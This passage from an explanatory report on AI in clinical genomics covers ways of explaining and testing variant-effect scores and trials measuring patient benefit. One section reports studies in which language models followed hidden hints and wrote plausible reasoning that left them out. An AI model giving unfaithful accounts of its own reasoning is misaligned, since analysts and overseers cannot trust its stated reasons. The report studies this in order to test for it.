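For a score that experts weigh with other evidence, it therefore seems right to require a method description and an evidence record, and to leave reasons for single scores optional until someone shows that they are faithful and improve decisions. This adds little work because experts must record their evidence anyway. Ranking software also needs to be tested on solved cases, because experts don't record evidence for variants they never looked at. If the software had left the boy's *ATP1A3* variant off its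 list, even an excellent explanation of the listed variants would not have revealed the mistake. Only counting the causes it misses in solved cases can show how often this happens.

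## Producing an explanation and testing whether it is true

A laboratory that wants to explain a single score can use several techniques. Some change the input and record how the output changes. Others trace the calculation inside the model, and a third kind involves building the model so that its reasons are visible from the start. Any of them can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong, either because it misdescribes what the model did or because it accurately describes a model that has learned something false about biology.

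### Changing one letter at a time

The most direct technique is in silico mutagenesis, which means making mutations on a computer. The researcher replaces each letter of a sequence with each of the other three, runs the model again and records the change:

effect = output for the altered sequence − output for the original sequence

Testing every single-letter change in a stretch of 20 letters requires 60 altered sequences. This adds nothing to the score for the patient's own variant, because that score already compares the model's predictions with and without the variant. Changing the surrounding letters is useful because it shows which signal the variant disrupts or creates.

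*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* gives an example from chromosome 22, where changing an A to a C lowers the activity of the gene *APOL4*. The researchers altered the 20 letters around the variant in both the A and C versions of the sequence. The letters that mattered looked like a splice donor, the signal that marks where a cell should start cutting a piece out of the gene's message. The variant disrupts this signal. An analyst could test that hypothesis in the patient's RNA.

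The technique can also show that a variant creates a signal. In some leukaemias, a small insertion switches on the cancer gene *TAL1* from 7,500 letters away. Without the insertion, no change within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on *TAL1*. With it, AlphaGenome's prediction depended on letters that form a binding site for the protein MYB, which laboratory work had already identified as the cause. The prediction also depended on a second site nearby whose role is unknown, and the method can't show whether this is a discovery or an error.

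In silico mutagenesis misses signals that have a backup. If a gene has two binding sites and either is enough to keep it active, changing a letter in one site doesn't change the prediction, so neither site appears to matter. The method is also slow on long sequences. AlphaGenome takes a million letters as input, and testing all three substitutions for each letter would take three million runs.

Effect sizes also need careful interpretation. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) notes that AlphaGenome has no calibrated threshold for a large effect, and that its developers say calibration may differ between classes of variant. An expert can compare neighbouring DNA letters in one picture, but shouldn't assume that an equally tall peak beside another gene means an equally large effect.

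### Gradients and Shapley values

Gradient methods are faster. A gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, and a computer can calculate it for every letter at once. But DNA letters don't change by tiny amounts, so the gradient can be a poor guide to a real mutation. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by moving gradually from a neutral baseline, such as a blank sequence, to the real one:

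contribution of a letter = (its real value − its baseline value) × average gradient along the way

The contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real sequence and the baseline. Changing the baseline changes the contributions, so a laboratory should know which baseline the software uses.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. They suit models that combine a few named inputs. Suppose that a program scores a variant from its predicted effect on splicing and from conservation, meaning how little that position has changed in evolution. The score is 0 with neither input, 1 with splicing alone, 0.5 with conservation alone and 3 with both. The calculation averages what each input adds over both possible orders:

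- splicing adds 1 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, an average of 1.75
- conservation adds 0.5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 1.25

The two values add up to the full score of 3. If conservation supplied much of a score, an analyst has reason not to count a conserved hot spot as separate evidence. Dividing the score this way is less meaningful when the inputs overlap heavily, because the method has to split credit for information they share.

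### Attention maps

Some models contain attention layers, which weight the information each position receives from other positions. Researchers often plot these weights as a map and interpret the map as showing which positions the model used. Such a map might link a variant to a distant control region, which would interest a geneticist.

Attention weights show where information could flow, but later layers may ignore it. İlgen and colleagues warn that attention need not reflect causal reasoning. In *Explainable AI for multi-omics in precision medicine*, Hasnain, Hameed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 studies that used explainable AI on genetic and other molecular data, and also say that attention may not represent what each input contributed. Attention is only one of several types of layer in Evo 2. The others are convolutions, which combine information from positions without producing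 attention weights, so a map of Evo 2's attention would leave out much of the calculation. Attention is therefore the weakest of these techniques for judging a variant, and an analyst should treat it as a hint about where to try in silico mutagenesis.

### Finding features inside Evo 2

Inside a DNA model, each position in the sequence becomes a long list of numbers. In the smaller version of Evo 2 the list has 4,096 numbers, according to *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*. A single number rarely has a meaning of its own, because the model mixes many biological patterns together. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. As *PairSAE* (2026) sets out, it converts the list *x* into a longer list of features *h*, then tries to rebuild the original from them:

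h = σ(E x + b₁)

rebuilt x = D h + b₂

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b₁* and *b₂* so that the rebuilt list is close to the original. It also forces nearly all the features to be zero at any one position, and σ prevents them from being negative. Because so few features can be non-zero at once, each tends to specialise.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained such a network on Evo 2's lists for a billion DNA letters. They searched for features that were more active in stretches with a known biological role. One feature responds to the last letter of an exon (a part of the gene that the cell keeps in its message), and another responds to the first letters of the next exon. A third responds just after mutations that shift a gene's reading frame. The exon features also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in Evo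 2's training data.

For one variant, a researcher can compare the features with and without the change. If the exon-end feature is no longer active, the variant may disrupt splicing. This is better than an Evo 2 score alone because it suggests a particular experiment. But a feature can be active without influencing the score, so the researcher has to switch it off inside the model and see whether the score changes.

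The features' names are also guesses that need testing. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions of all 16,384 features in a related protein model. A stricter approach is to count how often a feature coincides with a known element, as *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) did with protein binding sites on chromosome 14.

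Brixi and colleagues linked one Evo 2 feature to prophages, which are viral DNA in a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature independently and reports that it identified them cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a toolkit that includes sparse autoencoders, describes them as an initial step and not a fully validated tool for discovery. That seems fair, and for now it rules out using a feature as evidence in a patient's classification.

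### Models that show their reasons

Developers can also build explanations into the model. AlphaGenome already does some of this by separately predicting splicing, gene activity and DNA accessibility. The AlphaGenome Atlas goes further by breaking down each variant's impact score into contributions that add up to the score (Google DeepMind, *AlphaGenome Atlas*, 2026).

Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics site that examined the paper behind the Atlas, describes the calculation. For a single-letter change, the score uses 16 biological inputs: ten summaries of AlphaGenome's predictions, the AlphaMissense score, three flags for changes that cut short or otherwise disrupt a protein, and two measures of conservation. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

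score = (general weights + weights for this variant) × inputs + constants

The general weights are the same for every variant. A small neural network sets the other weights based on the variant's combination of inputs. The released score averages the outputs of six such models, and Shapley values show how much each input contributed.

If a breakdown shows splicing as the main contribution, a laboratory knows which experiment to do. But the breakdown only goes as far as the 16 inputs, so it doesn't show how AlphaGenome got from the DNA to the splicing prediction. For the boy's *ATP1A3* variant, it might only show that AlphaMissense supplied most of the score. That wouldn't show whether the altered pump is unstable or keeps its shape but fails to move sodium, because AlphaMissense gives a single number for both.

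The breakdown also explains a score that the developers trained to separate rare variants from more common ones, using rarity as a stand-in for harm. A large splicing contribution therefore means that splicing made the variant look like one that evolution keeps rare. A score of 20 places a variant in about the top 1% of single-letter changes, but does not mean it has a 99% chance of causing disease.

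The AI company Goodfire, working with Mayo Clinic, built a different system on Evo 2. According to Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, small classifiers called probes predict known biological features, such as splice sites and protein domains, from Evo 2's internal numbers. Comparing the probes' outputs with and without a variant gives a "disruption profile". A language model turns this profile, the pathogenicity score and facts about the gene into a paragraph. The accompanying dataset, *EVEE* (Pearce and colleagues, 2026), holds about 4,900 probe outputs for each variant, so the paragraph can mention only a small selection of them.

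Goodfire calls the predictions interpretable by design, but the probe that produces the pathogenicity score is separate from those that produce the disruption profile. Both kinds of probe read the same numbers from Evo 2 but may use different parts of them. A variant could therefore get a high score for one reason while the profile correctly shows a different disruption. The explanatory paragraph is best read as a hypothesis about mechanism, as Goodfire also describes it.

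A rule engine explains a variant's class with the list of ACMG/AMP points it used to calculate that class, so an analyst can delete one item to see whether the class changes. The list doesn't show whether the evidence behind each point is sound, and a point may come from an opaque score or a misread paper.

Few studies measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model transparent. The clearest measurement comes from *LAMBDA*, where the single prophage feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and an ordinary neural classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The Atlas score matched laboratory measurements better than its rivals in eight of ten gene-editing screens, despite its additive design. Pakpahan and colleagues contrast transparent early predictors such as SIFT with more accurate opaque ones, but the newer models also had far more data, so this comparison can't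 separate the effect of transparency from that of general progress. For tools that combine a few named inputs, a laboratory shouldn't accept opacity just because a seller says accuracy requires it.

### Ways to test an explanation

| Test | What the tester does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Masks the letters the explanation ranks highest | The prediction changes no more than after masking random letters |
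| Randomisation | Replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers | The explanation looks much the same |
| Planted signal | Puts a known signal into artificial DNA | The explanation points elsewhere |
| Agreement | Explains the same prediction by several techniques | The top-ranked letters differ |
| Laboratory comparison | Makes the change in cells and measures the result | The effect has another size or direction |

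Removal and randomisation both test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but neither is perfect. Masking part of a sequence creates an input unlike any the model trained on, so the prediction may change because of the gap itself. The randomisation test comes from image recognition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some popular explanation methods produced nearly the same picture after the model's weights were randomised, so those pictures mostly traced the outlines in the photograph.

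Tests on artificial DNA can also show that a feature has the wrong name. Evo 2's prophage feature responded to the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences. It still responded after Brixi and colleagues replaced the snippets with scrambled letters. The feature must therefore respond partly to the arrangement of repeats, so "viral DNA" is an incomplete description.

Laboratory comparisons test the model and the explanation together, so a failure could come from either. In the best example from genetics, according to Switzerland Omics, the Atlas researchers made 796 variants across 265 letters of the epilepsy gene *DNM1* and measured splicing in five cell types. The splicing part of the impact score's breakdown identified the disruptive variants with an average precision of about 0.94. This strongly supports the breakdown in that region, but SpliceAI, which laboratories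 already use, did almost exactly as well. Switzerland Omics would like to see the same test on many uncertain variants, with predictions fixed in advance.

The results are weaker for other control regions. AlphaGenome's predictions of how changes in short control sequences affect gene activity had a correlation of 0.57 with experimental measurements, or 0.65 when another model combined several of its outputs.

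Experiments can also mislead, because they test an explanation properly only if they make the same change as the computer analysis. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* compared the predicted effects of deleting binding sites for the protein CEBPB with experiments that removed the protein from cells. Some results agreed in direction, but others did not, partly because removing a protein affects the whole cell, whereas the simulation deleted a single site.

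### The 2026 audit of genomic explanations

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) argue that genomics researchers rarely test whether their explanations are true. They had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers on explainable machine learning in genomics and related fields, and checked 100 of them by hand, with 98% agreement. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one explanation method. In nearly half, they relied on judging whether the result made sense, and in fewer than 3% they did laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three successes and did not report how many other cases the researchers had examined.

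For its own test, the team then trained three DNA models to predict where five proteins bind, and applied five explanation methods to each. The methods included in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of many random changes. The right answers for over 88,000 sequences came from a database of binding sites supported by experiments.

The methods often disagreed. On average, the correlation between any two methods' rankings was below 0.4, and one pair's rankings showed no relation. The best-matching pair had an overlap of 0.494 in their top 20 letters, which Zhou and colleagues describe as agreeing on fewer than half. But their measure divides the number of shared letters by the number of distinct letters in the two lists combined, so 0.494 means that the pair typically shared about 13 letters out of 20.

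Some disagreement is also legitimate because the methods measure different things. In silico mutagenesis measures the effect of single changes, while another of the five methods measures how positions depend on each other. The researchers had to average that second method's results to get one value per letter.

The poor overlap with some known binding sites is harder to excuse. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, every method typically covered more than half of the true site. For MAX and GATA1, typical overlap was between 0.2 and 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP it was close to zero. SP1 binds in stretches rich in G and C, and TBP in stretches rich in A and T, so the models may have learned to recognise the general mix of letters instead of the site. If so, an explanation that missed the site could still have accurately shown what the model relied on.

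The removal test fits this reading, since masking the top-ranked letters hardly changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method had found what drove the models' predictions. But the predictions may not have depended on any small group of letters, in which case any method that highlights a few letters will give a false impression.

The paper's proposals come in three levels of effort. At a minimum, researchers should:

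- use at least three different kinds of method and report how well they agree
- compare the results with random rankings and shuffled sequences
- report results for every test case, and say how they chose any examples.

Researchers who can put in more effort should run removal tests, compare the results with those from random masking, and repeat the tests in different kinds of DNA. Those who go on to laboratory work should pick targets from the whole range of scores, register them in advance and publish the failures. If the explanation methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance, Zhou and colleagues advise stopping there.

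The advice is sound for research papers. The audit covered protein binding in three general DNA models, not patients' variants or the predictors that laboratories use, so its figures don't transfer directly to AlphaMissense or SpliceAI. A clinical laboratory could run a smaller version on its own solved cases. It might take 50 variants whose splicing effects it has confirmed in RNA, add 50 harmless ones, and count how often the software gives splicing as the reason in each group. Without the harmless variants, software that gave splicing as the reason every time would get a perfect score.

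### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a chart of letters. The best evidence on whether these reasons are faithful comes from outside genetics. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a nudge towards a wrong answer. In one version, the right answer to every worked example before the question was A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often followed the nudge, and a wrong suggestion from the user lowered one model's accuracy by 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the nudge.

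In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering. They added a hint to each question. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail did not indicate honesty. Newer models have replaced all of these models, and a laboratory would have to repeat the test on the one it uses.

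Genetics has natural hints of this kind. If a prompt includes a variant's existing ClinVar class, the model may adopt that class and then write a paragraph about protein structure to support it. The analyst would think two sources agreed when there was only one. A hint in the prompt had a similar effect on the language model in Ye and colleagues' hearing-loss program. A laboratory can test for this by rerunning the case without the ClinVar class and then with a false one. If the conclusion changes with the class but the written reasons never mention it, the reasons are unfaithful.

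Expert approval can't replace such a test. An expert reading an explanation can check that it names the right protein domain, cites a real paper and addresses the specific variant, but can't tell whether any of this affected the model's answer. Developers also train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which rewards text that readers find convincing.

Goodfire's evaluation has the same limitation. A language model graded explanations of 154 well-established ClinVar variants for accuracy, specificity and coverage of the mechanism. Including the disruption profiles raised the average grade from 2.8 to 3.8 out of 5. But a language model may have been trained on text about well-known variants, and the grades don't show what drove the pathogenicity score. Swapping in another variant's profile would be a useful check, since a faithful explanation should change with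 it.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A faithful explanation could still fail in the clinic if it makes people trust wrong answers more. In the only genetics experiment described so far, Sümer and colleagues found that wrong predictions from facial photographs misled geneticists about equally with and without explanations. Larger experiments in other fields mostly had similar results.

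Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomised 457 US hospital clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged written cases of acute breathing failure. The explanations were chest X-rays with the areas that influenced the prediction highlighted. Some predictions came from a normal model and some from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in older patients.

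| AI's predictions | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians had been right 73% of the time unaided. With the biased model, the highlighted image could show that the AI was relying on something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bone density. Explanations should expose this kind of error, but the improvement of about two percentage points was small enough to be due to chance.

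The form of an explanation can also affect trust. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, and others saw similar images from past cases. Marking the area made correct advice more persuasive, and physicians were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for past cases. It gave no protection against wrong advice, when physicians were right only 23.6% of the time with the marked area and 26.1% with past cases.

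Simple explanations may do harm. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections*, tested 220 clinicians on choosing antidepressants. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced the clinicians' accuracy when the recommendations came with brief, easily understood explanations.

These studies used written cases or single images, and most gave people little means of checking the AI's claim. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer. Verification is easier in genetics than in radiology. An analyst can open a cited paper, look up a variant's frequency or test the parents, and can often check a claim about splicing in the patient's RNA. Software for variant analysis would probably prevent more errors by linking each reason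 to such a check than by describing the reason in more detail. A trial could test this by planting wrong suggestions among real cases and counting how many the analysts catch with each version of the software.

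## Showing that patients benefit

Planting errors in a trial would show whether software makes analysts more accurate, but not whether it helps patients. An accurate score may not help if the analyst would have found the variant anyway, if the variant stays in the uncertain class, if the answer comes too late to affect treatment, or if no treatment exists. The table lists outcomes that would count as evidence of benefit.

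| Outcome | What a study would count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses made | Patients with a confirmed genetic cause | The laboratory might have found the same causes without the tool |
| Time to diagnosis | Days from the sample, or from the first symptoms, to a confirmed result | A clock that starts at sequencing leaves out the years before it |
| Variants correctly reclassified | Changes of class that later evidence supports | A tool that upgrades too many variants looks productive at first |
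| Treatment changed | Patients whose drugs, surgery or check-ups changed because of the result | The new treatment may be no better |
| Harm from wrong results | Needless treatment, or delay after false reassurance | Few studies follow people with negative results |
| Health | Survival, symptoms, daily functioning | Differences can take years to appear |

### Study designs, from weakest to strongest

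The easiest way to study a tool is to run it on old cases that experts have already solved. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* reports such a test of Talos, an open-source program for re-examining stored DNA data. When the parents' DNA was available, Talos recovered 90% of the known diagnoses and returned an average of 1.3 variants per case for analysts to review. This design is good at revealing what a tool misses, but it can't show that the tool finds anything new, because experts had already solved every case without it.

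In silent running, a laboratory runs the tool on new patients alongside its normal analysis but doesn't use the output in their care. Clark, Hildreth and colleagues (2019) came close to this in *Diagnosis of genetic diseases in seriously ill children by rapid whole-genome sequencing*. Their automated system analysed the genomes of seven critically ill infants in parallel with experts and made the same three diagnoses about 22 hours sooner on average. Silent running uses realistic cases, but it can't show how staff would respond to the tool's suggestions. A laboratory also has to decide in advance what to do if the tool finds a treatable disease that staff have missed.

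Studies that compare experts working with and without a tool measure how people respond to it. The best genomic example is the ClinGeX study, in which the tool roughly doubled the share of correct answers. But the participants worked on past cases, so their answers did not affect any patient's care.

A before-and-after study compares a laboratory's results in real care before and after it adopts a tool. Other changes over the same period can also affect those results. According to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, the disease catalogue OMIM adds about 200 entries a year, so a laboratory's diagnosis rate could rise without any new software.

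Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning the new approach at random, but in rare disease they can need more patients than are available. Suppose a laboratory diagnoses 30% of its patients and an AI tool would raise this to 32%. A trial that assigned patients to analysis with or without the tool would need about 16,800 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At UPMC's rate of about 230 children a year, reaching that number would take about 70 years.

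With genomic data, researchers can avoid this problem by having two analysts work on the same patient's file, one with the tool and one without. If only the analyst with the tool found the cause in 3% of cases, and only the other analyst found it in 1%, about 780 cases would be enough to detect the difference. The patient would benefit from whatever either analyst found. But because both analyses inform the same patient's care, this design can measure diagnoses but not their effect on health.

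### Reanalysing unsolved cases

A patient whose exome sequencing did not lead to a diagnosis can get one years later without giving another sample. Baylor Genetics (2026) describes a patient whose 2017 results included uncertain variants in eight genes. In 2024 the laboratory upgraded one variant, in *H3-3B*, to likely pathogenic, which fitted a known neurodevelopmental syndrome. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found that reanalysis after about two years diagnosed 10% of patients whose first analysis had not led to a diagnosis.

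Talos is the largest automated example. Each month it compares patients' stored variants with ClinVar and with PanelApp Australia, a public database of links between genes and diseases. It filters the variants by family inheritance and, where available, symptoms. After the first run, analysts see only variants whose evidence has changed. Microsoft's *Talos*, written by some of the tool's developers, reports 241 new diagnoses among 4,735 undiagnosed people (5.1%). Accredited laboratories confirmed all the likely causative variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. On average, patients were diagnosed 32 days after the new evidence became public.

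Talos uses filters and public databases, and its developers mention advanced AI models only as a future addition. Its results are therefore a useful baseline for claims about AI. About 32% of the new diagnoses came from links between genes and diseases discovered since the first test, 22% from new evidence about variants, and 45% from better filtering and analysis, including types of variant that the first test had not covered. If a company's AI model finds diagnoses in 5% of old cases, reanalysis with updated databases might have found most of them without it. To measure what the model adds, researchers would need to run a program like Talos on the same cases first.

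The study of 376 unsolved cases by OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital used strict checks, but it too couldn't show whether an ordinary reanalysis would have led to the same diagnoses.

An earlier study, *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients* (2020), shows more clearly where automation saves work. Software extracted up-to-date symptoms from 48 children's health records, and another program ranked the children's genetic variants. An analyst had a median of 11 variants to review per child, compared with 121 in the laboratory's manual process. An experienced analyst found six potential new diagnoses in these short lists.

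Yields vary with the patients and with how recently someone looked at their data. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports candidate variants in 2% of the cases reviewed at Boston Children's Hospital. A candidate still needs confirmation, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 5.1% for Talos.

### Rapid sequencing of newborns

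Critically ill newborns are among the patients most likely to benefit, because a result within days can arrive while doctors are still choosing a treatment. The best randomised trials in clinical genomics have studied these newborns.

In *The NSIGHT1-randomized controlled trial*, Petrikin, Cakici and colleagues (2018) assigned 65 infants to standard tests alone or standard tests plus rapid genome sequencing. Within 28 days, 31% of the rapid sequencing group had a genetic diagnosis, compared with 3% of the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because doctors were no longer willing to treat the two groups differently. These doctors had ordered other genomic sequencing for most of the control infants and moved five of them to rapid sequencing.

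Krantz, Medne and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Effect of Whole-Genome Sequencing on the Clinical Management of Acutely Ill Infants*. All 354 infants had their genomes sequenced, but they were randomly assigned to have the results sent to their doctors after either 15 days or 60. By day 60, doctors had changed the care of 21% of infants in the early group and 10% in the delayed group. By day 90, after the delayed group's results had arrived, that group's figure had risen to 28%. This is strong evidence that the results caused the changes. However, the main outcome was a change in care, which does not always improve a baby's health.

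The two trials compared rapid sequencing with standard tests, or early results with late ones, but neither tested AI. Some of the benefit can be credited to AI only if it makes results faster or more complete. The 22 hours saved for three infants suggest that it might make them faster, but nobody has shown that getting results in two days instead of three improves survival. A trial of AI could use the same delayed design, giving AI-assisted results to one group first.

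### NHS-Galleri, a trial that measured outcomes

Galleri is a blood test made by the US company GRAIL. Tumours shed DNA into the blood, and a machine-learning model looks for patterns of methylation, chemical marks on DNA, that suggest cancer. The model also predicts where in the body the cancer began. Unlike a variant predictor, Galleri screens apparently healthy people for cancer. This section includes it because GRAIL and England's National Health Service (NHS) ran a kind of trial that genomic AI tools almost never undergo.

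The team invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77, and 142,250 took part. Everyone gave blood, and the team randomly assigned each participant to have their samples tested or stored. Participants gave another sample in each of the next two years. Only those with a positive result were told, and nurses helped refer them to the NHS's usual urgent cancer clinics. The researchers took diagnoses from the national cancer registry, so they could follow people who had stopped attending.

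The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the number of people diagnosed at a late stage (III or IV) with any of 12 cancers that cause most cancer deaths. Simulations had predicted a fall of about 20%, but *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found no fall. In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer diagnoses in the tested group.

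| People diagnosed with the 12 types | Tested group | Control group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III or IV (main outcome) | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) |
| Stage IV only | 342 | 397 | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |
| Stage III only (separate count) | 360 | 287 | – |
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03–1.30) |

The test itself worked about as well as earlier studies had suggested. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.55% of people without cancer tested negative and that 52% of positive results led to a cancer diagnosis. The model's first prediction of where the cancer started was right in 87% of those cases. But the test caught only 31% of all cancers diagnosed within a year of the blood sample. The NHS could not have predicted from these figures that the number of late-stage cancers would stay the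 same.

The fall in stage IV cancers is encouraging because many of these cancers are incurable. It amounts to 55 fewer people, or about one for every 1,300 in the tested group. But the result is only descriptive, and so weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had planned to stop formal testing if the main outcome failed.

The NHS-Galleri trial's own summary quotes one of the trial's leaders describing a fall of more than 20%, which is true of the second and third rounds but not of the whole trial. The later rounds make the test look better because the first round had already found many cancers early, and those cancers counted against the test in that round. GRAIL (2026) argues that a yearly programme would look more like the later rounds. This is plausible, but confirming it needs longer follow-up.

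Follow-up should also settle whether finding the extra early cancers benefits patients. Some would have become dangerous, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused illness, in which case the test led to needless treatment. The researchers will compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits, although the trial isn't large enough to detect a modest difference reliably.

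Experts are split on how effective the test is. On September 23, 2026, an FDA advisory panel voted unanimously that it was safe but only 6–4 that it was effective, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The panel voted 7–2, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. One member who voted yes called his vote "hopeful rather than an accurate one", according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). The FDA doesn't have to follow the panel's advice.

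### Three devices out of 1,357

Few medical AI products have had a trial like this. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. Most of the other trials measured accuracy.

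The figure of three is probably too low. The team found trials mainly by collecting registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, some of which they couldn't read in full, so they could easily have missed a trial that a hospital ran on its own after the FDA's decision. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, but didn't look systematically for unregistered studies. The figure also excludes trials that measured deaths as a secondary outcome. The count of 34 "prospective" trials, however, may be too high, because the paper's own breakdown classes four of them as retrospective.

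It is also unclear what the right number would be, since some devices only sharpen a scan or measure an organ, and a trial of survival would make little sense for them. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't say whether AI is worse in this respect. The study is at best indirect evidence about genomics, because radiology accounts for 78% of the devices and genetics has no category of its own. Laboratory-developed tests such as UPMC's are not on the FDA's list. Still, trials of patient outcomes would look uncommon even if the true count were several times higher.

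### What payers ask for

A regulator may be satisfied well before insurers and public health services, which want to know whether a result changes what doctors do, whether that change helps the patient, and whether the benefit is worth the price.

*Project Baby Bear* (2021), by Dimmock, Caylor and colleagues, describes a study funded by California's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. Five hospitals gave rapid genome sequencing to 184 infants in intensive care. Of these infants, 40% received a diagnosis, in a median of three days, and doctors changed the care of 32%. The project cost $1.7 million and saved an estimated $2.2 million to $2.9 million. But every infant had the test, so the savings depend on estimates of what care would have cost without it.

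Payers have treated Galleri cautiously. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* reports that NHS England planned to run a pilot outside the trial if early results looked extremely promising. NHS England arranged for named officials to see a confidential report on the first year, and the pilot did not go ahead.

In the United States, a law signed in February 2026 allows Medicare, the programme mainly for people over 65, to cover such tests from 2028. According to MedChi (2026), Maryland's medical society, a test must first have FDA approval and show clinical benefit. People already 68 at the start of 2028 would not qualify unless the test later received a top federal rating, according to Legisletter's *Nancy Gardner Sewell Medicare Multi-Cancer Early Detection Screening Coverage Act* (2026). For now, Americans typically pay $700 or more for Galleri themselves.

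Insurers usually pay for an exome but not for AI software that only helps to interpret it. The seller therefore has to convince the laboratory, which may care more about staff time than about patients' outcomes. This may partly explain why so few companies measure those outcomes.

### Staff time, record systems and liability

Computing rarely limits reanalysis. Microsoft puts the cost of annotating 1,000 genomes for Talos at about $11, and each later monthly run at a few cents per group of patients. After the first pass, analysts had to review only one new variant per 200 patients in each cycle, or about 24 a month for a group the size of the Australian one. Someone still has to confirm each finding, locate the family and explain the result. *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* describes a system in which reanalysis often happens only if a patient gets a new referral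 or a clinician asks for it.

Good software can also fail because its data are incomplete. *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis* describes a pilot at a London hospital and a Nashville medical centre, with 20 patients at each. The software could handle missing or extra stretches of DNA, but neither site was equipped to supply that information. Such a variant mattered for another Baylor patient, who had one harmful copy of the gene *RAPSN* on record from 2018. The laboratory found a deletion in the other copy only in 2024, after improving its methods.

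Liability is less settled. In 2007 a laboratory reported a toddler's variant in the epilepsy gene *SCN1A* as uncertain, and the boy died the following year. His mother sued, alleging that a correct classification would have led his doctors to stop drugs that can worsen his disease. In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics* (2018), the South Carolina Supreme Court held that a genetic laboratory can count as a health care provider under the state's malpractice law. The ruling didn't decide whether the laboratory had been negligent.

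AI adds a record of what the software suggested. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A geneticist who rejects the software's "most likely" tag would be wise to write down why. Fear of liability could also push laboratories to report more uncertain variants than patients need to hear about.

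Automated reanalysis also requires someone to reinterpret old results and contact the families, and *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* leaves open who must do this. A laboratory that checks every month will sometimes learn of a diagnosis after the doctor who ordered the test has moved on, so it should agree on who will contact families before it starts automated reanalysis.

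### Are trials too slow for models that change?

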